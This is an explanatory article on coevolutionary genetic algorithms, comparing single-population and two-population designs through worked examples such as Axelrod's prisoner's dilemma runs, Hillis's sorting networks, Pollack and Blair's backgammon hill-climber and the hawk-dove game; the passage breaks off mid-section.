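# Coevolutionary genetic algorithms with separate populations

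## Genetic algorithms in which agents score one another

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and lets the high scorers leave more offspring. John Holland set out the method in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Usually the score comes from a fixed measure, such as the length of a delivery route. In a coevolutionary genetic algorithm, the score comes from matches with other candidates that are evolving at the same time, so an unchanged candidate can score well in one generation and badly in the next.

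Coevolution lets a programmer breed players for a game that nobody yet plays well. It also causes problems that a fixed test does not, and one common response is to breed the opponents in a separate population.

### The loop of an ordinary genetic algorithm

Every agent has a genotype, the inherited description from which the computer builds it. The genotype may be a string of bits, a list of numerical weights or a program. An agent's fitness is the score that determines how many offspring it has.

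Take a toy case in which the genotype is eight bits long and fitness is simply the number of 1s. Four random strings make up the population. Their scores add up to 14, and a common selection rule gives each string a share of the four places in the next generation in proportion to its score:

| Genotype | Fitness | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10111011 | 6 | 1.71 |
| 11010010 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 01100001 | 3 | 0.86 |
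| 00000100 | 1 | 0.29 |

A string can't be copied 1.71 times, so the algorithm draws copies at random with these odds. Suppose it draws two copies of the top string, one each of the next two, and none of the last. The algorithm then pairs the copies and recombines them. In the simplest version, it cuts both strings at the same point and swaps the tails. Cutting after the fourth bit turns 10111011 and 11010010 into 10110010 and 11011011, and turns the other pair, 10111011 and 01100001, into 10110001 and 01101011. Finally, the algorithm mutates the strings by giving each bit a small chance of flipping. If the third bit of 11011011 flips, the result is 11111011, which scores 7.

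Average fitness has risen from 3.5 to 5, and the loop starts again. Most of the gain came from selection, which raised the average to 4.75 by dropping the worst string and keeping two copies of the best. Recombination only moved the 1s around, and a lucky mutation added the rest of the gain. Over many generations, though, recombination and mutation matter a great deal, because selection alone cannot produce a string that was not there at the start.

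### Tasks without a fixed yardstick

The toy case works because anyone can grade a candidate by counting its 1s. The textbook *Essentials of Metaheuristics* (Luke, 2013) describes this family of methods as tools for problems where you can't say how to find a good solution but can grade one. Games don't fit that description well, because a chess program can be graded only by its results against particular opponents.

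To develop the best strategy for one side of a game, you would want to test it against the best strategy for the other side, which you almost never have. Koza calls this a "chicken and egg" situation in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*. A programmer who did have a perfect opponent would have little need to evolve another. A merely strong opponent is not much help either, at least early on. Random chess programs all lose to it and score zero, so selection has no basis for preferring one over another.

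Other tasks have a clear standard that is impractical to apply in full. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell evolved rules to decide whether a string of 149 bits holds more 0s or more 1s. Checking any one answer is easy, but there are 2^149 possible strings. Their experiments tested each rule on nine strings per generation, so its score depended on which nine were chosen.

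Coevolution can work without a fixed fitness measure because the evolving agents test one another. Each agent's score therefore depends on its current opponents. Koza gives the example of a population of boxers who throw only left punches. A boxer who can block only lefts will look excellent in that population but mediocre against someone who uses both hands. Koza calls the score against the current opponents relative fitness and the score against an optimal opponent absolute fitness. The algorithm measures only relative fitness. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, attributes the field's special difficulties, including the difficulty of judging whether an algorithm is making progress, to this "lack of an explicit yardstick".

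The two main designs differ in where an agent's opponents come from. In one-population coevolution, an agent plays members of the population it breeds in. In two-population coevolution, agents breed only within their own population, and the algorithm scores them only in matches against members of the other.

### Axelrod's experiment with one population

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an early one-population experiment, almost as an afterthought to a different one. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the standard payoff table, reproduced in the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does,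 yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Repeating the game changes the situation because players can respond to earlier moves. Tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, won Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated game.

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether a genetic algorithm could find an equally good strategy from a random start. His genotype was a string of 70 letters, each C or D, which allows about 10²¹ strategies. Sixty-four letters gave the move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history to begin from. Each generation had 20 agents. Agents with an average score got one mating, those one standard deviation above average got two, and those one standard deviation below got none.

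In the main experiment the opponents were eight fixed strategies from the tournament, and results against them accounted for 98 percent of the variation in tournament scores. After 50 generations the typical agent did about as well as tit for tat. In 11 of 40 runs the populations did substantially better by defecting on the first move, working out from the reply whom they could exploit, and establishing mutual cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod did not take this as proof of a better strategy, because these agents had adapted to eight particular opponents in fixed proportions and he thought they were probably not robust in other surroundings.

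He then did ten more runs in which each agent played the other 19 members of its own population. Cooperation fell at first, because few agents responded to it and defecting against an unresponsive player scores higher than cooperating. The trend reversed after ten or twenty generations, as agents appeared and spread that returned cooperation and did not let defectors exploit them for long. Later researchers took up the design. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, also scores every strategy against the current population.

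### The replicator equation

A payoff table and one equation are enough to reproduce the gist of that reversal. Axelrod's matches lasted 151 rounds. Suppose that a population holds only two genotypes, tit for tat and one that always defects. The total payoff to the agent named on the left is then:

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 453 | 150 |
| Always defect | 155 | 151 |

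The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, turns such a table into a forecast of which genotype will spread:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − F)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population with genotype i, fᵢ is that genotype's average payoff against the current mix of opponents, and F is the average payoff in the whole population. A genotype's share grows at the rate by which its payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when its payoff is below that average.

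If a tenth of the agents play tit for tat, they average about 180 points and the defectors about 151, so tit for tat grows. If fewer than one in 299 play it, tit-for-tat players almost never meet each other, the defectors come out slightly ahead, and tit for tat dies out. The payoff table is the same in both cases, but the genotype frequencies differ, so this selection is called frequency-dependent.

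The equation models selection without recombination or mutation, so no new genotype can appear, and it assumes an infinitely large population. With two populations, each has its own equation, and fᵢ becomes the average payoff against the mix of genotypes in the other population.

### Self-play and takeover

In the table above, tit for tat succeeds because it earns 453 points against itself. A copy match is a match between two agents with the same genotype. Copy matches are hard to avoid in one-population coevolution because selection makes copies. Axelrod's agents never played themselves, but their 19 opponents would have included any copies that recombination and mutation left intact.

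Copy matches are a form of self-play. Literally, self-play means that one agent takes both sides of a game. In machine learning, the term usually also covers training an agent against itself, its copies or its earlier versions.

Above the threshold of one in 299, the replicator equation predicts that tit for tat will keep growing until it takes over, meaning that one genotype and its near-copies fill the population. Takeover also happens without coevolution. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, saw it in runs with ordinary scoring on populations of 65,536. One solution, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread until their variants made up most of the genetic material, after which the population usually stopped improving. Axelrod noted that even genes with little effect on fitness could become universal, simply because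 the whole population descended from a few individuals that happened to carry them.

### Koza, Hillis and the second population

Around 1990 John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Daniel Hillis, of the computer maker Thinking Machines, each published an algorithm in which two populations tested each other.

Koza's genotypes were small programs, and recombination swapped a branch of one program for a branch of another. He bred 300 programs to play the X side of a simple game and 300 to play the O side. The players took turns choosing left or right, five choices in all, and O then paid X an amount that depended on the path. With perfect play on both sides, the payment is 12. Each program's fitness was its average result against all 300 programs on the other side, and the algorithm was never given a perfect player for either side to score them against. A perfect O program appeared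 in generation 1 and a perfect X program in generation 14. By generation 38 there were 188 perfect O programs and 74 perfect X programs. Fitness was relative, as in the boxing example, so the perfect X programs averaged 19.11 rather than 12 because many of their opponents still played badly.

Hillis worked on sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He called the networks hosts and bred them against parasites, each of which was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A network's score depended on how well it sorted the lists, and a parasite's score was the number of lists its network failed to sort. Hosts and parasites evolved in what he called "independent gene pools", and he got better networks faster when the parasites evolved too.

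*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) names Hillis as the first to propose coevolution in evolutionary computing and traces the field from his work to Rosin and Belew's methods for choosing opponents. This gives slightly too little credit to work with one population. Axelrod's ten runs came three years before Hillis's paper, and Koza also cites John Miller's evolved prisoner's dilemma players of 1988 and 1989.

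Both two-population systems were competitive: one side's gain is the other side's loss. Koza's game is the clearest example, since O loses exactly what X gains. In a cooperative system, the populations' interests align. Casas describes the usual arrangement, in which each population evolves one part of a solution, and the algorithm joins the parts, scores the whole, and gives each part credit based on that score. The prisoner's dilemma fits neither label, because the two players can earn a combined 6, 5 or 2 points in a round, depending on how they play.

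### Two claims about separation

One of the two main arguments for a second population is that it prevents self-play. An agent in population A meets only agents from population B, so it can never face itself or a sibling. In Koza's and Hillis's work self-play was impossible anyway, because a program that plays X cannot play O and a list of numbers cannot sort anything. The argument matters more, but is also easier to doubt, when both populations breed the same kind of agent. Two populations of Axelrod's 70-letter strings could in principle evolve the same string, and an agent could then face a copy of itself.

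The other claim is that a second population prevents one genotype from taking over. Hillis reasoned that once many networks share a flaw, test cases that expose it score well and multiply, which lowers the fitness of those networks. This reasoning does not apply to perfect play, which gives opponents nothing to exploit. In Koza's run, almost two-thirds of the O programs ended up playing perfectly despite a separate population of opponents. Koza counted programs by their behaviour, however, and programs with quite different code can make the same moves, so his count does not show how many genotypes those 188 programs had.

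## What happens when agents are scored within one population

A program that never pairs an agent with itself, like Axelrod's, can still pair it with its copies. If k of the N agents share a genotype, each of them has N − 1 possible opponents, and k − 1 of those are copies. The chance that a randomly drawn opponent is a copy is therefore

(k − 1)/(N − 1)

An agent with a unique genotype never meets a copy of itself. If 25 agents in a population of 50 share a genotype, the chance that a randomly chosen opponent of one of them is a copy is 24/49, or 49 percent. The chance would be 50 percent if agents could also play themselves, so the ban on self-play makes little difference.

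Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, use the same fraction to calculate a genotype's average payoff in a population that holds one other genotype:

f = [a(k − 1) + b(N − k)]/(N − 1)

Here a is the payoff from a copy match and b the payoff against the other genotype.

In the large class of games that are both symmetric and zero-sum, a is always zero. A game is symmetric if both players have the same options, and zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, write the two conditions together as f(x, x′) = −f(x′, x), where f(x, x′) is what x earns against x′. When x plays a copy of itself, its payoff must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. Copies therefore draw on average, though in a game with dice one copy will often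 beat the other by luck.

Matches between copies in such games use computing time but give no information for selection. If all 50 agents play one another, there are 1,225 matches, and 300 of them are between the 25 copies. If the number of copies grows to 45, they play 990 matches among themselves, or 81 percent of the total.

### A takeover in seven generations

Suppose that genotype X beats genotype Y in 90 percent of their matches. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and copies average 0.5 against each other. In a large population where X has share p, the average scores are:

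X: 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p

Y: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p

X scores 0.4 more than Y at every value of p. Both scores fall as X spreads, because X is a harder opponent than Y, but they fall by the same amount. The population average stays at 0.5, since the two players in any match share one point.

Under fitness-proportional selection, the rule from the eight-bit example, X's next share is its current share times its score divided by the average. A share of 10 percent becomes 0.1 × 0.86/0.5, or 17.2 percent. Repeating the calculation gives:

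| Generation | Share of X | Average score of X | Matches that pair X with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.86 | 18% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 0.83 | 28% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 0.79 | 41% |
| 3 | 44.9% | 0.72 | 49% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 0.64 | 46% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 0.57 | 28% |
| 6 | 94.3% | 0.52 | 11% |
| 7 | 98.6% | 0.51 | 3% |

X spreads because it plays better, and the copy matches do nothing to slow it down. Once X fills the population, every match is a copy match, so every agent averages 0.5 and selection has no differences to act on. Recombination also stops working, since swapping the tails of two identical strings gives back the same two strings. Only mutation can then produce anything new. A graph of average fitness would not show any of this, because the line is flat throughout.

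A genotype can also take over by chance. Knight and colleagues use the Moran process, a model that at each step copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to payoff, and removes one at random. Without mutation, the population always ends up with a single genotype. A genotype with no advantage that starts as a single agent takes over a population of N agents with probability 1/N, or one in 14 in the largest populations they studied. With the payoffs above, their formula gives a lone X among 13 Ys about an even chance of taking over.

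### Genotypes that gain from their own numbers

In a symmetric zero-sum game, copies of a genotype can't raise its average score by playing one another. In other games they can, so a genotype may do well mainly because it is common. In the earlier payoff table, for example, tit for tat died out below a certain share of the population and spread above it.

Coordination games make the effect stronger. Suppose agents follow either a left-hand or a right-hand convention. Two left-handers earn 1 point each, two right-handers earn 2 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If left-handers make up a share p of the population, they average p points and right-handers average 2(1 − p). The left-hand convention therefore spreads whenever p starts above two-thirds, although everyone would earn more under the right-hand one. A lone right-handed mutant in a left-handed population scores zero, so selection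 removes the better convention each time mutation reintroduces it.

The scoring rule can create the same problem in a game that looks zero-sum. In football leagues, a win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Two copies of an agent average 1 point per game if they always draw, but 1.5 if they take turns losing to each other.

Copies can also evolve ways to recognise each other. Knight and colleagues evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and scored them on how often they took over a population that began half-filled with another strategy. Two of the three resulting strategies begin with moves that work as a password. One cooperates twice, defects once, and goes on cooperating if its opponent has done the same. The third strategy, which evolved with 1 percent noise in the matches, has no password, perhaps because a single move changed by noise would break one.

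Among the 164 strategies in the study, those with such a handshake were the best at resisting newcomers, whereas strategies bred for total payoff were the best at invading. One handshake strategy defects against almost every other strategy, including friendly ones, so a newcomer that plays well can still fail against it because it lacks the handshake. The handshake helps only when copies of the strategy are present. In populations of two, the strategy that always defects ranked second, since a lone defector never faces another one.

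### Backgammon with a population of one

The extreme version of one-population scoring keeps a single agent and tests it against a slightly altered copy. Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a backgammon player this way in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had shown that a neural network could learn the game by playing itself. His program, TD-Gammon, later became one of the best players in the world. Tesauro used temporal-difference learning, which trains a network to estimate the expected outcome from each position. Pollack and Blair suspected that his success came mostly from self-play and the nature of backgammon, so they replaced temporal-difference learning with about the simplest method available.

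That method was hill-climbing, which makes a small random change and keeps it if the result is better. Their network rated board positions, and the player chose the legal move that led to the highest-rated position. The network had 3,980 weights, all zero at the start. In each generation the program added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won more than half, it became the champion.

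The networks improved quickly and then got worse. Two similar backgammon players are hard to tell apart in a few games, and a challenger with lucky dice could replace a better champion. Pollack and Blair named this the "Buster Douglas effect", after the boxer who held the world heavyweight title for a few months in 1990. First, they had the players meet in pairs of games, with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so two identical networks would always win one game each. Second, when a challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's instead of replacing the champion.

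Pollack and Blair measured progress against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The champion's win rate rose from zero to about 33 percent in 20,000 generations and then began to fall. Challengers were also succeeding more and more often, the opposite of what Pollack and Blair had expected. They thought this happened because small changes to a good player leave most of its moves the same. The challenger is then nearly as good as the champion, and four games can't show which is better, so the weights drift. To counter this, they required challengers to win five games out of six after generation 10,000, and seven out of eight after generation 70,000. By generation 100,000 the champion won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval.

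Ten more runs on the same timetable produced only one competitive player. In the other nine, the standard for challengers rose before they were winning often enough. Pollack and Blair then had the program raise the standard whenever challengers' success rate passed 15 percent over 1,000 generations. All ten runs produced competitive players, though none quite matched the first. The first run had evidently benefited from a timetable fitted to it by hand.

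They also tested whether the opponent had to evolve. In this version, the champion and challenger each played the same third player with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the champion lost every game and the challenger won every one. Learning against a weak fixed opponent started fast and then slowed, while learning against a strong one started slowly and sped up later. Using the current champion as the third player worked better than any fixed opponent they tried, which is the paper's best evidence for scoring agents against members of their own population. An opponent at the learner's own level keeps the chance of winning near 50 percent, where a small improvement is most likely to change the result.

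Pollack and Blair's best players, which won up to 45 percent of their games against Pubeval, were weaker than Tesauro's networks of 1992, although Pollack and Blair had believed them to be about as good. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested those networks, and the one with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56 percent. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average and a world-class human player. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best player reached 41 percent. Its weights were still tiny when progress stopped, so the network could only compute something close to a weighted sum of its inputs. Hill-climbing may therefore have stalled because random changes to thousands of weights rarely find anything more complex, which would have little to do with the choice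 of opponents. Tesauro still found it surprising that the method worked at all.

### Mediocre stable states

Hill-climbing by self-play should have failed much earlier, judging by similar programs in other games. Those programs tended to play the same kinds of game repeatedly, then lost to anyone who played differently. Pollack and Blair explain this by treating learning as a game between a teacher, who gains by exposing the student's weaknesses, and a student, who gains by avoiding correction. In hill-climbing, the challenger is the teacher and the champion is the student.

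The champion keeps its weights until a challenger beats it. It can avoid losing by playing well, or by steering every game into positions where small changes to the weights make no difference. In tic-tac-toe or chess, for example, it could play for a draw each time. If it draws every game against slightly altered copies of itself, no challenger wins more than half of them, and the weights never change again. The players can also stick to one style of game, or take turns throwing games with bad early moves.

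Pollack and Blair call these dead ends "mediocre stable states". Each is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, but it is an equilibrium of the learning process rather than of the game itself. A player stuck in one can still be easy for an outsider to beat.

Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes how something similar can happen in a full-sized population. In a chess-like game with open and closed positions, some genes might steer play into closed positions while others improve play there. The more often games are closed, the more useful the second kind of gene becomes, and the better agents get at closed positions, the more they gain by steering towards them. Eventually open positions stop occurring in matches, so a mutation that improves open play has no effect on anyone's score and selection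 can't favour it. A second learner, evolving separately as the opponent, can break this loop by specialising in closed positions itself. But if it steers towards them too, the loop may grow to include both learners.

Several features of backgammon work against this. Draws are impossible. The dice push games into positions that neither player would have chosen, and almost any position can lead to almost any other, so no single move confines the rest of the game. Early mistakes are also rarely decisive. Pollack and Blair had their final network play itself, collected 100 positions at each stage of the game, and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. The chance of winning usually stayed between 15 and 85 percent as long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other. A player therefore can't reliably throw a game with a few bad opening moves. Pollack and Blair argue that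 dice alone would not be enough, since Monopoly also uses dice but an early lead there keeps growing.

These measurements show that backgammon has the features, but not that the features prevented stalling, because Pollack and Blair did not try the same algorithm on a game without them. Later work suggests that a population of one is a handicap in other games. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) ran the hill-climber and eight other algorithm variants on six small games without dice, including tic-tac-toe. Most of the algorithms needed millions of games to find perfect play, or never found it. Another one-population algorithm, which used recombination and an archive of past agents, did better than the hill-climber.

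Benford and Lehre (2024), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, cite their earlier proof about a class of symmetric zero-sum games. In these games, no coevolutionary algorithm that keeps only one individual between generations can find the best strategy efficiently, but one with a population very probably can. Lehre and Lin, in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-Evolutionary Algorithms*, prove a similar result for a game with two different sides, where algorithms that keep a single pair fail and large populations with low mutation rates succeed.

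### The case for one population

A single population of reasonable size avoids the worst of this problem and takes less computation than two populations. In a symmetric game, any agent can play any other, so scoring 50 agents against one another takes 1,225 matches. Scoring two populations of 50 against each other takes 2,500 matches and produces two sets of players for the same game.

Agents can also be scored against a sample of their population. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds bred programs that steer simulated vehicles and scored each new program against six others picked at random from its own population. This takes 6,000 pairings for every 1,000 new programs, compared with 499,500 if 1,000 programs all play one another. In one run of about 215,000 programs, the evolved player he selected for testing scored 49.3 percent over 100 games against the perfect strategy.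 One population was enough for both roles in tag, chasing and fleeing, because each program could check whether it was "it".

Luck was a problem here too, because with so few games a "mediocre-but-lucky" program might get a high score and take over. When removing programs, Reynolds therefore chose half of them at random, regardless of fitness, so that a winning strategy had to keep winning. He also added mutation after earlier runs lost their diversity.

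A single population has also done well at backgammon. In *GP-Gammon*, Azaria and Sipper bred 128 programs that played only one another, in a knock-out tournament with 50 games per pairing. Their best program won 56.8 percent of its games against Pubeval, and one from a run with more computing power won 58 percent, compared with 40 percent for the hill-climber. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of population size, though, because the programs started with hand-written functions for such things as the risk of being hit, and by Azaria and Sipper's count they trained on five to twenty times as many games as the hill-climber.

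Two separate populations can also drift apart in ability until the results of their matches are useless. Benford and Lehre (2025) note that a single population may avoid this, and the fastest algorithm in their six games used one. It stores the probability of each possible move at each position rather than a set of agents, draws two players from these probabilities, and shifts the probabilities towards the winner's moves. Adding a small random push back towards even odds, strongest where the algorithm had not yet settled on a move, made it faster in all six games. In Chomp, the average number of games it needed fell from about 13,800 to 6,200. The algorithm differs from the two-population ones in more than the number of populations, so its lead can't be credited to the single population alone.

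Takeover is not always permanent. Suppose X fills a population of 50 and a mutation produces Z, which beats X 60 percent of the time. Z plays only against X, so it scores 0.6 against an average of 0.5. Under fitness-proportional selection, its numbers grow by about a fifth per generation while it is rare. A single Z still has about a 30 percent chance of leaving no copies in the first generation, but mutation can produce it again. If nothing beats X more than half the time, X is already a strong player. In games such as hawk-dove, where aggressive and peaceful types each do best while they are rare, one population keeps both types without an added mechanism to preserve diversity.

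Invasion does not guarantee progress, however. Benford and Lehre (2024) give an example from a small version of Nim, in which players start at 6 and take turns subtracting 1 or 2, and a player who cannot move loses. Three strategies form a cycle in which each beats the next, whoever goes first. Each can invade a population of the strategy it beats, so the population can cycle indefinitely, even though a perfect strategy exists.

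## What a separate population changes and what it leaves alone

When the agents of population A play only agents from population B, the average payoff of genotype i in A is

fᵢ = aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + aᵢ₃y₃ + …

Here aᵢⱼ is what genotype i earns against genotype j, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the genotypes' shares of population B. No share from population A appears in the formula, so until B changes, an agent in A earns the same whether it is the only one of its kind or has 44 copies.

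Under the replicator equation, a genotype in A grows at the rate fᵢ − F, where fᵢ is its payoff and F is the average payoff in A. F depends on which genotypes are common in A, but it is the same for every genotype. The difference between two genotypes' growth rates therefore equals the difference between their payoffs, as Hofbauer (1996) points out in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, and B alone determines that difference.

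### Copy matches and how they can return

If a genotype has 25 copies in a single population of 50, each copy draws another copy as its opponent 49 percent of the time. With two populations, that chance equals the genotype's share of population B, which is normally zero, so a genotype can no longer raise its score by becoming common in its own population. The passwords that some prisoner's dilemma strategies evolved are useless here unless B evolves them too.

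This holds only if the program keeps the populations apart. It must not start both from the same seeds, move agents between them, or copy one population's champion into the other. If A's champion replaces one of B's 50 agents, copies of the champion in A meet it in 2 percent of their matches, and the percentage rises if the champion spreads in B. Short genotypes can also be identical by chance. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so if each population starts with 50 random strings, any given string in A has an 18 percent chance of also appearing in B. With Axelrod's 70-letter genotypes, the chance is negligible at the start.

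Separating the populations does not eliminate repeated matches. Suppose population A holds 45 copies of genotype X and five copies of Y, and population B holds 50 different genotypes. A full round takes 2,500 matches but contains only 100 different pairings. Each pairing with X occurs 45 times, and unless chance affects the result, 44 of those matches give no new information.

### Takeover against an unchanging opponent

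In the earlier example, X beats Y in 90 percent of their matches. Suppose X starts with a tenth of population A, and population B consists entirely of Y. In A, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 0.5, for an average of 0.54. Under fitness-proportional selection, X's share rises from 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.9/0.54, or 16.7 percent, in one generation. It reaches 98.6 percent after eleven generations, compared with seven in a single population.

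The delay comes from the selection rule. X scores 0.4 more than Y in both cases, but the rule divides each score by the average, which stays at 0.5 in a single population and climbs towards 0.9 in A. The replicator equation does not divide by the average, so it predicts the same speed of takeover with one population or two.

Only a change in B can stop X from spreading in A, and that change must lower X's score more than Y's. A generally stronger opponent may not do that. If B evolves a genotype that beats X 60 percent of the time and Y 95 percent of the time, X still scores 0.4 against it and Y only 0.05, so X keeps spreading.

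A true counter works differently. Let Z beat X 80 percent of the time but only break even with Y, and let Z start with 2 percent of B:

| Generation | X in A if B stays all Y | X in A if B also has Z | Z in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 54% | 52% | 7% |
| 6 | 79% | 74% | 33% |
| 8 | 92% | 78% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 48% | 99% |
| 12 | 99% | 13% | almost 100% |

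Z, the counter to X, barely grows while X is rare, because Z has no advantage against Y. X therefore grows to well over half of A before Z is common enough to matter, and X starts to shrink only when Z holds more than four-sevenths of B. By then Z is taking over B. In the end, Y fills A and Z fills almost all of B.

If Z appears by mutation only after the last Y has died out, every agent in A is an X, and they all lose to Z equally. Selection then cannot favor any of them over the others until mutation produces a new alternative.

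### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis's experiment is the best-known evidence that an evolving opponent can prevent a takeover. Each step of a sorting network, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list with as few exchanges as possible. For 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969. The 60-exchange network, by Milton Green, is still the smallest known. *Optimal sorting networks*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists proofs of the minimum only up to 12 inputs.

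Hillis stored each network as 15 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome described four exchanges. The network included an exchange once if both chromosomes in a pair specified it, and included both exchanges if they differed. Networks therefore had between 60 and 120 exchanges, and a long network that worked could gradually become shorter as its paired chromosomes became more alike. Hillis also gave every network the 32 exchanges with which most of the smallest known networks begin, so only the remaining exchanges had to evolve.

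A sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so 65,536 tests are enough to verify a network with 16 inputs. In the runs without parasites, Hillis scored each network on a random sample of tests and let the better half of the population breed. He placed the networks on a grid whose opposite edges joined, and they mated with near neighbours. Runs lasted up to 5,000 generations.

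These runs ended in the takeover described earlier. Where several solutions were equally good, each occupied its own area of the grid, and crosses between them failed along the borders. The best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 record. Hillis also noticed that after the first few generations, almost every surviving network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

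In the second set of runs, the parasites evolved on the same grid, and each network faced the tests carried by the parasite at its own location. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster and showed no tendency to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations.

His explanation has two parts. Parasites penalize widely shared flaws, which produces what he calls waves of "epidemic and immunity" that keep the population changing. They also make testing more efficient, because easy tests die out and a few hard ones are enough to distinguish good networks from bad.

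The experiment does not show which part mattered more. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without letting them evolve, but he described only the evolving version because it gave the most interesting results. He does not say how many runs produced the figures of 65 and 61. The control used random tests, so the experiment compared evolving opponents with random ones, not with one-population coevolution.

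### Tests that evolve to exploit a common flaw

Pagie and Mitchell later observed the first part of Hillis's mechanism in an experiment. They evolved a population of 900 rules to find the majority value in a 149-bit string. A rule repeatedly updates every bit based on its own value and those of its three neighbours on each side. The rule is correct if every bit takes the original majority value within 320 steps. In one version of the experiment, 900 test strings evolved alongside the rules. The other version was the same except that the program drew new random strings every generation.

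Rules of the best type appeared in 86 of 100 runs with evolving tests and in only two of 100 with random ones. Almost all the other runs stopped at a cruder rule, such as one that turns everything to 0 unless it finds a long block of 1s, which it lets spread. Random strings seldom expose this rule's errors, because a long block of 1s usually occurs in a string with a majority of 1s. Evolution produced strings of mostly 0s with one long block of 1s, which the rule misclassifies. While the crude rules led the population, such strings were far more common than chance would predict, and only better rules could classify them correctly.

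Pagie and Mitchell gave a test string more credit for defeating a rule if the string was an easy case, which kept the strings from becoming impossibly hard. They also found signs that the best rules could become less general by adapting to the evolved strings.

Biological research supports the idea behind Hillis's argument, but it also supports the opposite outcome. *Human and pathogen genotype-by-genotype interactions in the light of coevolution theory* describes how pathogens that infect the most common host genotype make it decline, then adapt to the next most common, which can preserve several genotypes for a long time. *Candidate innate immune system gene expression in the ecological model Daphnia* describes another possibility, in which one genotype spreads through the whole population, which then stays uniform until the next useful mutation. There is evidence for this in bacteria and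 the viruses that infect them.

Tellier and Brown (2011), in *Spatial heterogeneity, frequency-dependent selection and polymorphism in host-parasite interactions*, attribute the difference between the two outcomes to whether a gene's success depends on its own frequency, which they call direct frequency dependence. In Hillis's argument the dependence is indirect, because a common network loses fitness only after the parasites have changed.

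One example is a plant gene that blocks parasites carrying a matching gene. Resistance itself lowers a plant's fitness, and the ability to evade it lowers a parasite's. Resistant and susceptible plants do equally well at a certain mixture of gene versions, but in a single location any departure from that mixture grows until one version has taken over in the plants and one in the parasites. The mixture can become stable if plants or parasites migrate between places where these fitness losses differ. As a version becomes common in one place, more of its copies leave than arrive, so its growth slows. Dividing the organisms among identical places does not have this effect.

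### Hawks and doves in one population

The hawk-dove game shows the difference between direct and indirect dependence with very little arithmetic. John Maynard Smith and George Price devised it in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes by display instead of fighting to the death. As Sigmund (2011) sets it out in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until one side is injured, at a cost C to the loser. A dove leaves as soon as its opponent becomes violent. Two hawks average (V − C)/2 each, and two doves average V/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

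| | Against hawk | Against dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a single population where a fraction h are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3h and a dove averages 1 − h, so the hawk's lead is 1 − 2h. Hawks spread when they make up less than half the population and decline when they make up more. Neither genotype can take over, because each loses its advantage as it spreads. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both types average 0.5 per match.

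### Hawks and doves in two populations

Now let hawks have share p in population A and share q in population B. A's hawks meet only B's agents, so their lead over A's doves is 1 − 2q. For B's hawks it is 1 − 2p. The replicator equations are:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

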